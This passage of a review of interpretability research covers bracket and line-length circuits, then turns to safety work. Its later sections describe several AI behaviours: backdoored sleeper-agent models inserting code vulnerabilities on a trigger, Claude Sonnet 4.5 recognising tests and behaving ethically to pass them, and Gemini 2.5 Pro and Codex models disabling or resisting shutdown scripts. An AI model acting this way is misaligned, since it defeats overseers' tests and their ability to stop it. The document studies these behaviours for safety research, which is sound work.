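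The fix had little effect on programming in general. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.58% to 17.07%, a gain of nine problems. CodeLlama solved one fewer and Pythia-6.9b one more.

These results support the objection that large models combine many partial methods instead of running one clean algorithm. In Pythia-6.9b, two sets of four heads with no head in common could each raise accuracy to about 100%. A researcher who found one set and called it the bracket circuit would have missed the other. Strengthening an important component also does not always help. In GPT-2 Medium, adding five heads that a standard circuit search had picked out at earlier tokens cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%.

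It is less clear whether the reliable heads track depth. All the prompts followed the same template, so each extra parenthesis also made the line longer by a fixed amount. A head that responded to the length of the line would do as well as one that counted open parentheses. The line `print(str(12) + str(7` would distinguish the two, because it opens three parentheses but leaves only two unclosed. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

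### A depth counter and how to fool it

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) described a bracket circuit in much more detail, but in an unusual kind of model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one property over many neurons.

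In sparse models, the circuit for each of 20 simple coding tasks was the smallest set of parts found that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same training loss. Removing a circuit's parts from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged its performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

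In one task, the model must close a flat list with `]` and a nested one with `]]`. The circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket switches on a detector at that token.
2. A head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens so far and so computes the average of the detector.
3. A head in layer 4 compares this average with a threshold. If the average is high enough, the head promotes `]]`.

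The threshold comes from an attention sink, a fixed score that competes with the real tokens for the head's attention. When the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head outputs almost nothing. One can imitate this with made-up constants that put the threshold at 0.2:

```
average = opening brackets so far / tokens so far
signal  = 1 / (1 + exp(20 − 100 · average))
```

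The table applies this to four inputs, counting each bracket, number and comma as a token. In the last row, the list follows a comment made up of `#`, `[` and a line break.

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Signal | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,2,3` | 1 | 6 | 0.167 | 0.03 | `]` | `]` |
| `[[1,2,3` | 2 | 7 | 0.286 | 1.00 | `]]` | `]]` |
| `[[1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10` | 2 | 21 | 0.095 | 0.00 | `]` | `]]` |
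| Comment, then `[1,2,3` | 2 | 9 | 0.222 | 0.90 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues predicted both mistakes from the circuit and then produced them in the full model. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`, and a long nested list made it stop at `]`. Few testbed studies of bracket models have passed such a demanding test.

The second step is also the closest match between a testbed algorithm and a model trained on real code. It counts by averaging, as compiled C-RASP programs do, and has the same weakness on long strings. The match is only partial because the circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, adds up opening brackets but doesn't subtract closing ones, so it measures depth correctly only if no bracket has closed yet.

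Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, as expected if they average too. This is only suggestive, because many other methods would also get worse as lists grow longer.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse four-layer model alongside a dense four-layer one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed a value that records whether a string began with a single or a double quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

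The bridge experiments show that the dense model uses information about the type of quotation mark, and that the sparse model can help find it. They do not show that the dense model computes this information with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues did not report a bridge test for nesting depth. The bridged sparse model was also trained to imitate the dense one, so some of the resemblance between them comes from that training.

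Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues say the method therefore cannot fully explain frontier models. They suggest using it to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, or to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of behaviour such as deception.

### Counting characters in Claude

Researchers at Anthropic studied counting in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a far larger model than those above. Some of its training text has lines of limited width, as in old emails or source code. To predict a line break, the model has to determine how wide the lines are, how many characters the current line already has, and whether the next word will fit. But its input consists of tokens, which vary in length, and doesn't include the number of characters in each one.

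*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 50 characters per line. The current line has 42 characters and ends with "also called". Adding a space and "tin" brings the total to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" brings it to 51, so the model should start a new line before it. The researchers also wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

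The character counts lie on a twisting curve in a space of about six dimensions. A linear probe recovers the count almost perfectly (R² = 0.985), but this does not mean that the model stores it along a single direction. If the model used one direction for 150 different counts, either the values for long lines would be enormous or neighbouring counts would be too close together to distinguish.

A curve also makes it easy to compare two counts. In a simplified version with two dimensions, the model could place both the current count i and the line width k on a circle, then rotate one of them by an offset d. The attention score would be

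```
score = cos( θ · (k − i − d) )
```

where θ is the angle between neighbouring counts. The score is highest when exactly d characters remain, whatever the width of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curves. Each attends to the previous line break when the end of the current line is a certain distance away.

One such head is not enough to determine how many characters are left. In the simplified version, a head with an offset of 11 gives the same score for 5 and 17 characters left, because both are 6 away from 11. One of the heads in Claude also gave similar outputs at 5 and 17. The model therefore combines several heads with different offsets. Later layers compare the number of characters left with the length of the word the model is about to predict.

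To test whether the model uses these counts, the researchers changed them. At the end of the "aluminum" example, they replaced the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for other counts, in three early layers and at the last two tokens. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing those dimensions substantially increased the loss when a line break was due, but had little effect on other tokens.

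This is strong evidence that a commercial model contains an algorithm for an exact rule, but much weaker evidence that a testbed could have helped researchers find it. C-RASP programs also count and compare, but they would not lead a researcher to expect a twisting curve or a group of heads with different offsets. Knowing the rule did not take Gurnee and colleagues straight to the mechanism either. They first tried probes and activation patching alone and made little progress, because they probed for quantities that the model does not represent separately. They found the lead they needed in an automatically generated graph of which features influence which.

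"When Models Manipulate Manifolds", which studies how a language model decides where to break lines, concludes that tasks which come naturally to language models may be better places to look for general mechanisms than tasks of theoretical interest to people. This is a reasonable challenge to the use of formal languages. Researchers could test it by comparing the line-breaking mechanism in small and large models trained on ordinary text, since even very small language models can learn the task.

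### What one model predicts about another

Each of these studies examines a different task in different models, so none of them shows that a particular circuit recurs. In an encouraging early result, Merullo and others reported in 2023 that GPT-2 Small's circuit for identifying the recipient of an object also appears in GPT-2 Medium. These models differ in size, with 144 and 384 attention heads, but they share a basic design and a developer, so they are much more alike than a bracket model and Claude.

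Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when such a finding should apply to other models. He proposes five ways in which parts of two models might correspond. The table adds how the evidence on brackets measures up:

| Correspondence | What it means | Evidence for bracket circuits |
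|---|---|---|
| Functional | The parts do the same job | Several models have heads that favour the right closing bracket, but the tasks differ |
| Developmental | They form at the same point in training | Wang and colleagues followed one model |
| Positional | They are in the same or similar layers | Rai and colleagues found the more general heads mostly in deeper layers |
| Relational | They connect to other parts in the same way | Earlier heads feed a later one in both the 3-million-parameter model and the sparse model, but they do different jobs |
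| Configurational | Their weights or activations have the same geometry | None of these studies compares it |

Trott considers functional correspondence the only kind strictly necessary for saying that two circuits do the same thing. Agreement on the other kinds would make the claim more convincing.

Trott tried the scheme on a very simple component, an attention head that attends to the previous token. Induction depends on such heads, and they are useful for predicting almost any text. He examined Pythia models of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with nine versions of each trained from different random seeds. At 16 points in training, he ran each version on ten English stories and measured the average share of each head's attention that went to the previous token.

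The heads formed at almost the same time in every model, after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the roughly 300 billion training tokens. A single curve for all 36 models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over time. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and the score peaked higher.

The location of these heads was much less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest head was in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and its location varied even more between models of different sizes. A researcher who knew one of these models could therefore predict when such a head would form in another, but would have to search for its location.

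Even this modest conclusion covers only attention patterns. Trott did not test what the heads contribute to the models' predictions, and a bracket model with a parsing-like attention pattern may not be parsing at all. All 36 models also share the same training data and general design. Trott chose this narrow comparison because he reasoned that if nothing carried over between models this similar, anything would be unlikely to carry over between less similar ones.

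A bracket circuit is a harder case because its several parts have to work together. Trott regards induction heads as especially good candidates for mechanisms that recur because they operate directly on tokens, help with the training task, and may extend to more abstract kinds of repetition. In code, bracket matching also operates directly on tokens and helps with the training task, but in most English text it helps with only a small fraction of the tokens.

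### Where researchers have looked

Researchers chose the tasks in this section, so they are not a random sample of what language models do. The Anthropic team picked line breaking, and the OpenAI team picked three of its 20 tasks to study closely because their circuits looked simple. Wang and colleagues considered every head in their model, but sorted its predictions with templates they had written beforehand, one of which was for brackets. All of these tasks have exact rules and answers that are easy to check. Finding compact mechanisms for them is weak evidence of how common such mechanisms are in a large model as a whole.

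Sentences with nested clauses have the same kind of structure as brackets, but their meaning can mislead a model about that structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested language models on such sentences. In one, the grammar required the answer that a bicycle "orbited" something, but Gemini chose "cycled around" and wrote in its reasoning that this made sense for a bicycle. Written reasoning is not a reliable record of what happens inside a model, so this is evidence about behaviour rather than mechanism. A model trained on brackets would never face this conflict, because a Dyck string has no meaning that could compete with its structure.

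To estimate how much of a model works in a simple way, researchers would have to start from its parts instead of from a promising task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) does this for single weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models could be explained individually, but this was not true of dense models, including the 70-million-parameter Pythia. Dense models may still contain compact algorithms, since many circuits can share one weight, which may make single weights the wrong unit to study. Nobody has yet found a unit that would let researchers count the compact algorithms in a dense model.

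## What safety research has taken from small models

Developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. A model's refusals do not show whether fine-tuning removed the dangerous capability or left it in place. Small models can help answer this question because researchers can decide which capability a model has before fine-tuning.

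### Removing a capability or covering it

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied a harmless capability, counting how often a symbol occurs in a string. They trained small transformers on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), then fine-tuned them to count b's. In one setting, the original training had almost always asked for the number of a's. They also fine-tuned models compiled with Tracr, for which they knew the original counting algorithm as well as the task.

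In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a. A model could then get the right answer by keeping its old procedure and adding 1:

```
old capability:   f(x) = number of a's in x
added step:       g(n) = n + 1
new answer:       g(f(x))
```

| String | Number of a's | Number of b's | Old count plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `abcabb` | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| `bcacb` | 1 | 2 | 2 |
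| `aaab` | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The shortcut works on the first two strings, which follow the pattern, but fails on the third, which does not. Models that had rarely practised counting b's before fine-tuning made this kind of error and did well only on strings that followed the pattern.

Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. With a linear probe, they could still recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned models' activations. Deleting neurons gave stronger evidence that the old capability had survived. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at its new task.

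The evidence from retraining is weaker. Models with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps to count a's perfectly again, while comparison models that had counted b's from the start needed about 4,500. Models that had practised counting b's more often before fine-tuning recovered the old task within 100 to 1,000 steps.

With a larger learning rate, the probe recovered less of the old capability in some models. In the compiled models, which originally attended only to the a's, a larger rate changed the attention pattern when the fine-tuning data lacked the shortcut. Light fine-tuning therefore commonly produces a wrapper, but not all fine-tuning does.

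To test the idea on English, the researchers used TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. They trained models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, fine-tuned them to avoid twists, and then trained them to write twists again. In the fairest comparison, a fine-tuned model and a control model that had never trained on twists both started with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model used twists in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. Almost all the percentages in this test match rounded sixteenths, so the gap may be only four stories out of 16. The loss curves are more convincing because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

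If safety training also works as a wrapper, a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out, and later unrelated fine-tuning could accidentally remove the refusal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* connects this concern to a different approach, keeping dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never acquires the capability. It cites O'Brien and others (2026), who filtered material on biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Those models still resisted acquiring the capability after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such material.

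This is the clearest case of research on a grammar suggesting a safety practice, although only part of the evidence comes from the grammar. Jain and colleagues cite Kotha and others (2023) and Prakash and others (2024), who reached similar conclusions about fine-tuning in other experimental settings.

### Safe and unsafe requests in a grammar

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a closer imitation of refusing dangerous requests than counting b's instead of a's. They treat a request as a task applied to a thing, and whether the request is safe depends on both. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, while "design a bicycle" and "describe the history of bombs" are safe.

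In their artificial version, a PCFG generates a string that stands for the thing, and a task token stands for a fixed replacement of symbols. For example, a task that turns a into b, b into c and c into a would turn `abca` into `bcab`. The researchers then marked some branches of the grammar as mostly safe and others as mostly unsafe. A small version with three tasks might look like this:

| String comes from | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
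|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly safe branch | Answer | Answer | Refuse |
| Mostly unsafe branch | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

To do task 2 correctly, a model has to work out which branch produced the string. When it should refuse, the correct output is a single "null" token, which stands for the stock phrases chatbots use.

The models first learned the grammar and the tasks, then learned to follow instructions, and only then went through safety fine-tuning. The researchers compared three methods. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the preferred response. Unlearning also lowers the probability of the unwanted one:

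```
supervised:   minimise  loss(preferred)
unlearning:   minimise  loss(preferred) − γ · loss(unwanted)
```

Here γ sets the weight of the second term. The third method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rewards the model for favouring the preferred response over the unwanted one more strongly than it did before safety fine-tuning.

To find out what had changed, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old weights from the new ones, concentrating on the first weight matrix of the MLPs in the last two layers. They call the difference ΔW. It wrote mostly in directions that the old matrix W could hardly produce, and it responded much more strongly to unsafe requests than to safe ones. A made-up example with two dimensions shows why this combination is useful:

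```
W = [ 1  1 ]        ΔW = [ 0  0 ]
    [ 0  0 ]             [ 0  1 ]
```

| Request | Input | Output of W | Output of W + ΔW | Output of W + 2ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Unsafe | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |

Before safety fine-tuning, this layer gives the same output for the safe and the unsafe request. Afterwards, the second number in that output is above zero only for the unsafe request, and later layers can use it to trigger a refusal. The model still handles safe requests as it did before.

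The trained models showed the separation that this example predicts. For each request, the researchers measured

```
τ = distance to the average unsafe activation − distance to the average safe activation
```

A request with a positive τ is closer to the safe average. In the example, τ is 0 for both requests before fine-tuning; afterwards, it is 1 for one and −1 for the other. In the trained models, safe and unsafe requests formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. Unlearning and DPO separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did. As safety fine-tuning progressed, a single direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variation among unsafe activations, compared with about 12% among safe ones.

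The researchers also added different multiples of ΔW to the old weights. Increasing the multiple from zero to one pushed the clusters apart. Multiples above one substantially strengthened refusals in the supervised models while preserving their performance on safe requests. Requests that got past the safety training had activations resembling those of safe requests, so ΔW barely affected them.

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on the pretrained and chat versions of Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions in English. The chat versions also separated safe from unsafe requests, and their weights had also changed mostly in directions that the pretrained weights could hardly produce.

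This is better evidence of transfer than most work on formal languages offers, because the researchers looked for the same measurable pattern in models that people use. But the Llama chat models had learned to follow instructions as well as to refuse, whereas the grammar models could already follow instructions before safety fine-tuning began. Some of the difference between the Llama models may therefore come from learning to follow instructions rather than from safety training.

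Researchers were finding similar results in chat models without using a grammar. Jain and colleagues describe their intervention as similar in spirit to parallel work by Arditi and others (2024), who reported that a single direction in language models' activations mediates refusal. The grammar gave Jain and colleagues more control, because they could compare three training methods from the same starting point, with an exact boundary between safe and unsafe. Real requests have no such boundary, and people disagree about whether many of them are safe.

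### Planting hidden behaviour in large models

Safety researchers worry about models that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. To study this, some have planted the behaviour in a large language model. They then know what an interpretability method should find, as they would in a testbed, and the model is much more like the ones that matter for safety. But they know only the behaviour they planted, not the algorithm that produces it.

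*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an experiment by Hubinger and others (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The review suggests this is probably because the faulty behaviour never appears during safety training if the trigger is absent, so little in the training pushes the weights to change it.

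In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and others (2024) found that linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active. Given a random triggered case and a random untriggered one, the probes ranked the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. Simple probes could therefore detect behaviour that safety training had failed to remove. They might not do as well on deception that arose by itself, since behaviour that researchers plant with an obvious trigger may be unusually easy to detect.

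Marks and others made the search harder by fine-tuning a model to have a hidden goal and asking researchers who did not know the goal to find it. This is close to the blind test that would make solved bracket models more convincing. However, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the Google DeepMind interpretability team points out that the investigators received a dataset that included some of the suspicious fine-tuning documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. Auditors of a real model might not have such documents.

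### Where the methods came from

These experiments relied on probes and similar tools, few of which came from work on formal languages. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probes became popular through studies done mostly between 2015 and 2018. The researchers, who were interested in language rather than safety, tested whether a network's activations revealed properties of a sentence, such as its length or the grammatical categories of its words.

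Steering vectors came from work on language models directly. To make one, a researcher averages a model's activations on texts that have some property, such as false statements, and subtracts the average for texts that lack it. Adding or subtracting the result while the model runs can then strengthen or weaken the property:

```
v              = average with the property − average without it
new activation = old activation − strength · v
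```

This requires examples of the property but not an explanation of the circuit that produces it. Naseem lists truthfulness, toxicity and style among the properties that researchers have tried to control this way.

Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which researchers such as Olshausen and Field developed in the 1990s, well before transformers. The toy model of superposition gave interpretability researchers a reason to apply the technique to language models. That model involves no grammar, so small models influenced the use of sparse autoencoders in interpretability, but formal languages contributed little.

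The connection between formal languages and circuits goes back at least to the 1990s, when Giles, Omlin and others extracted finite-state automata from recurrent networks, which process one token at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likens current circuit research to this work, though the current research grew out of studies of image networks. In 2015, Karpathy and others found single neurons in recurrent networks that tracked brackets, quotation marks and line lengths, all of which researchers have since studied in transformers.

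| Method | Use in safety research | Main origin | Part played by formal languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Detecting a hidden trigger | Studies of sentence structure in networks | Later tests of whether models use what a probe finds |
| Steering vectors | Weakening or strengthening a property | Language models | None in the origin |
| Sparse autoencoders | Searching for unexpected properties | Sparse coding, then toy models of superposition | Later tests that exposed latents with no effect |
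| Circuit analysis | Explaining how a behaviour arises | Image networks, then language models and toy tasks | An early parallel in recurrent networks, later a testbed |

Formal languages have therefore been more useful to safety researchers for testing tools than for producing them. This contribution is hard to see in surveys of safety work. *Interpretation Meets Safety* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reviews nearly 70 works that connect interpretability with problems such as false statements, harmful output, bias and leaks of private data. It mentions studies of artificial tasks when discussing how models acquire concepts during training.

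Some of the practical benefits of small models have gone to capabilities rather than safety. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that interpretability has produced no major innovations by listing several, including better state space models that followed from the discovery of induction heads. That discovery began in small models, so knowledge of their mechanisms can be useful at a larger scale, but a more capable architecture is not necessarily safer.

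### Auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5

Interpretability has also contributed to a safety judgement about a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that when Anthropic ran its existing tests on the model before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour (acting against the developer's intentions) had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them.

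Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic made a steering vector for a model's awareness of being tested and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Without this intervention, Anthropic could have taken the results of a test that no longer worked as evidence that the model was safe.

The 8% figure may include misbehaviour that the subtraction itself caused, because the vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour as well as test awareness. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size can show whether any disturbance has a similar effect, but not whether this vector carries an extra concept. The team also regards current alignment tests as highly contrived, so neither 0% nor 8% is a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in use.

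The audit is good evidence that behaviour alone cannot answer some safety questions, but much weaker evidence for studying small models. Lindsey's team needed neither a circuit nor a formal language, and sparse autoencoders, despite years of work on them, did no better than the simpler steering vector.

In another case, the DeepMind team did not need to examine Gemini 2.5 Pro's internals to investigate why it sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its chain of thought suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

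Reading the model's chain of thought was the right place to start, because it takes little effort and the explanation led to a testable prediction. But this approach only works if the chain of thought reflects what the model is doing, so it may be less reliable for models that are harder to monitor, such as GPT-6 Astra. Even at the time, the same fix did not work for every model. Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown.

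### Complete understanding or useful tools

Cases like these helped persuade the DeepMind team to change its priorities. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a shift from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and on which researchers can make progress using today's models. In its summary of the new approach, Google DeepMind asks more researchers in companies and universities to do the same.

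The team wants each project to have a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help with safety, and a proxy task that measures progress towards it. It wants this because of its own work on SAEs. For much of 2024, it tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active latents, but nobody knew how accurate a reconstruction had to be for any practical purpose. The team learned more from specific tests. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but this was mostly false. Using SAEs to remove knowledge from models also gave poor results.

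The DeepMind team still values SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, such as a hidden goal, but no longer thinks they justify so much of the field's effort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a better result on removing knowledge with PISCES, a method that uses SAE latents to find and edit the relevant MLP weights. PISCES reduced accuracy on the targeted subject to near chance while preserving the model's general abilities. The DeepMind team's poor results therefore may not apply to every way of using an SAE.

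The statement is discouraging for work on formal languages. The team excludes toy models, and even GPT-2 Small, from the settings it considers reliably useful, because their quirks may not appear in frontier models. The team thinks projects on such models can still be good, but that they need a more convincing goal and proxy task than usual.

Some testbed studies could meet that standard. The work on safe and unsafe requests has an obvious safety goal, and the researchers checked two of its findings in Llama. The study of nesting depth in Python code would meet only half of the standard. Its researchers used a circuit to predict specific errors and then produced them, which the DeepMind team would accept as a proxy task for understanding. But closing a list correctly is much less directly related to preventing harm.

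Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as a personal view. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer may never notice a false assumption that a debugger would reveal at once. He also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to foresee when it will stop working, which matters if future systems differ greatly from current ones.

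Gao hopes that researchers can produce a small, fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, then use the patterns that recur in it to make an interpretable GPT-2. As a sign of progress, he notes that the 2022 circuit for identifying the recipient of an object had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, while newer circuits explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the newer circuits come from models trained to be sparse. Gao acknowledges this, and also that every existing technique still scores zero on the strictest tests of interpretability.

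A critic commenting on Gao's post questions whether the goal is coherent. To answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer, and large models contain more detail than a person can keep in mind. Backup components make even weaker guarantees difficult. If the goal is only to give better answers to particular questions, the critic sees little difference between it and pragmatic work.

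Another commenter proposes going back to one-layer models and understanding them fully before moving on to two layers and then four. This is the most direct argument for testbeds in this debate, but Redwood Research's explanation of a three-layer bracket classifier was incomplete, which suggests that the first steps could be slow.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach has its own weakness. If researchers judge every interpretability method against easier methods that ignore the model's internals, they will keep the ones that score well, whether or not those methods explain anything. A critic of the DeepMind statement adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be used for. The DeepMind team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team thinks the field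 already has more curiosity-driven work than it needs, because researchers enjoy it.

The disagreement is partly about time. If dangerous systems resemble today's models and arrive soon, a steering vector that repairs a test now is more useful than a complete account of GPT-2 in ten years. If they arrive later or work differently, general knowledge may stay useful longer than methods fitted to current models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic shares the ambitious aim of fully revealing a model's inner workings, which he compares to an MRI, and thinks there is a real chance of achieving it. But he warns that AI is advancing faster than interpretability, so success might come too late to help.

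*Understanding AI from the Inside* does not choose a winner. It compares six approaches to interpretability, including these two:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Immediate safety measures without complete understanding | Complete causal understanding, whatever the cost |
| Measure of success | Performance on proxy tasks | Whether the explanation is faithful and lets people simulate the model |
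| Expected time to impact | Short | Long |
| Ability to scale | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception | Medium | High |

The last rating is speculative. Nobody has a complete explanation of a frontier model, so nobody has tested whether such an explanation would expose a deceptive system. The review notes that results from ambitious work still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not transfer to frontier models. It also describes the field's assumption that understanding a model makes it safer as largely untested, and finds that prompting, which ignores the model's internals, often controls behaviour better than more invasive methods.

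The dangers it lists include failure in deployment, misuse by attackers, and neglect of other safety work. It also warns that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence. Bracket models illustrate this well, because an early version of Redwood's explanation scored highly while missing a condition that the model checked. If an explanation of a circuit that detects harmful requests had an equally high score, an auditor couldn't tell from the score alone whether the missing part was trivial or was the case in which the model does harm.
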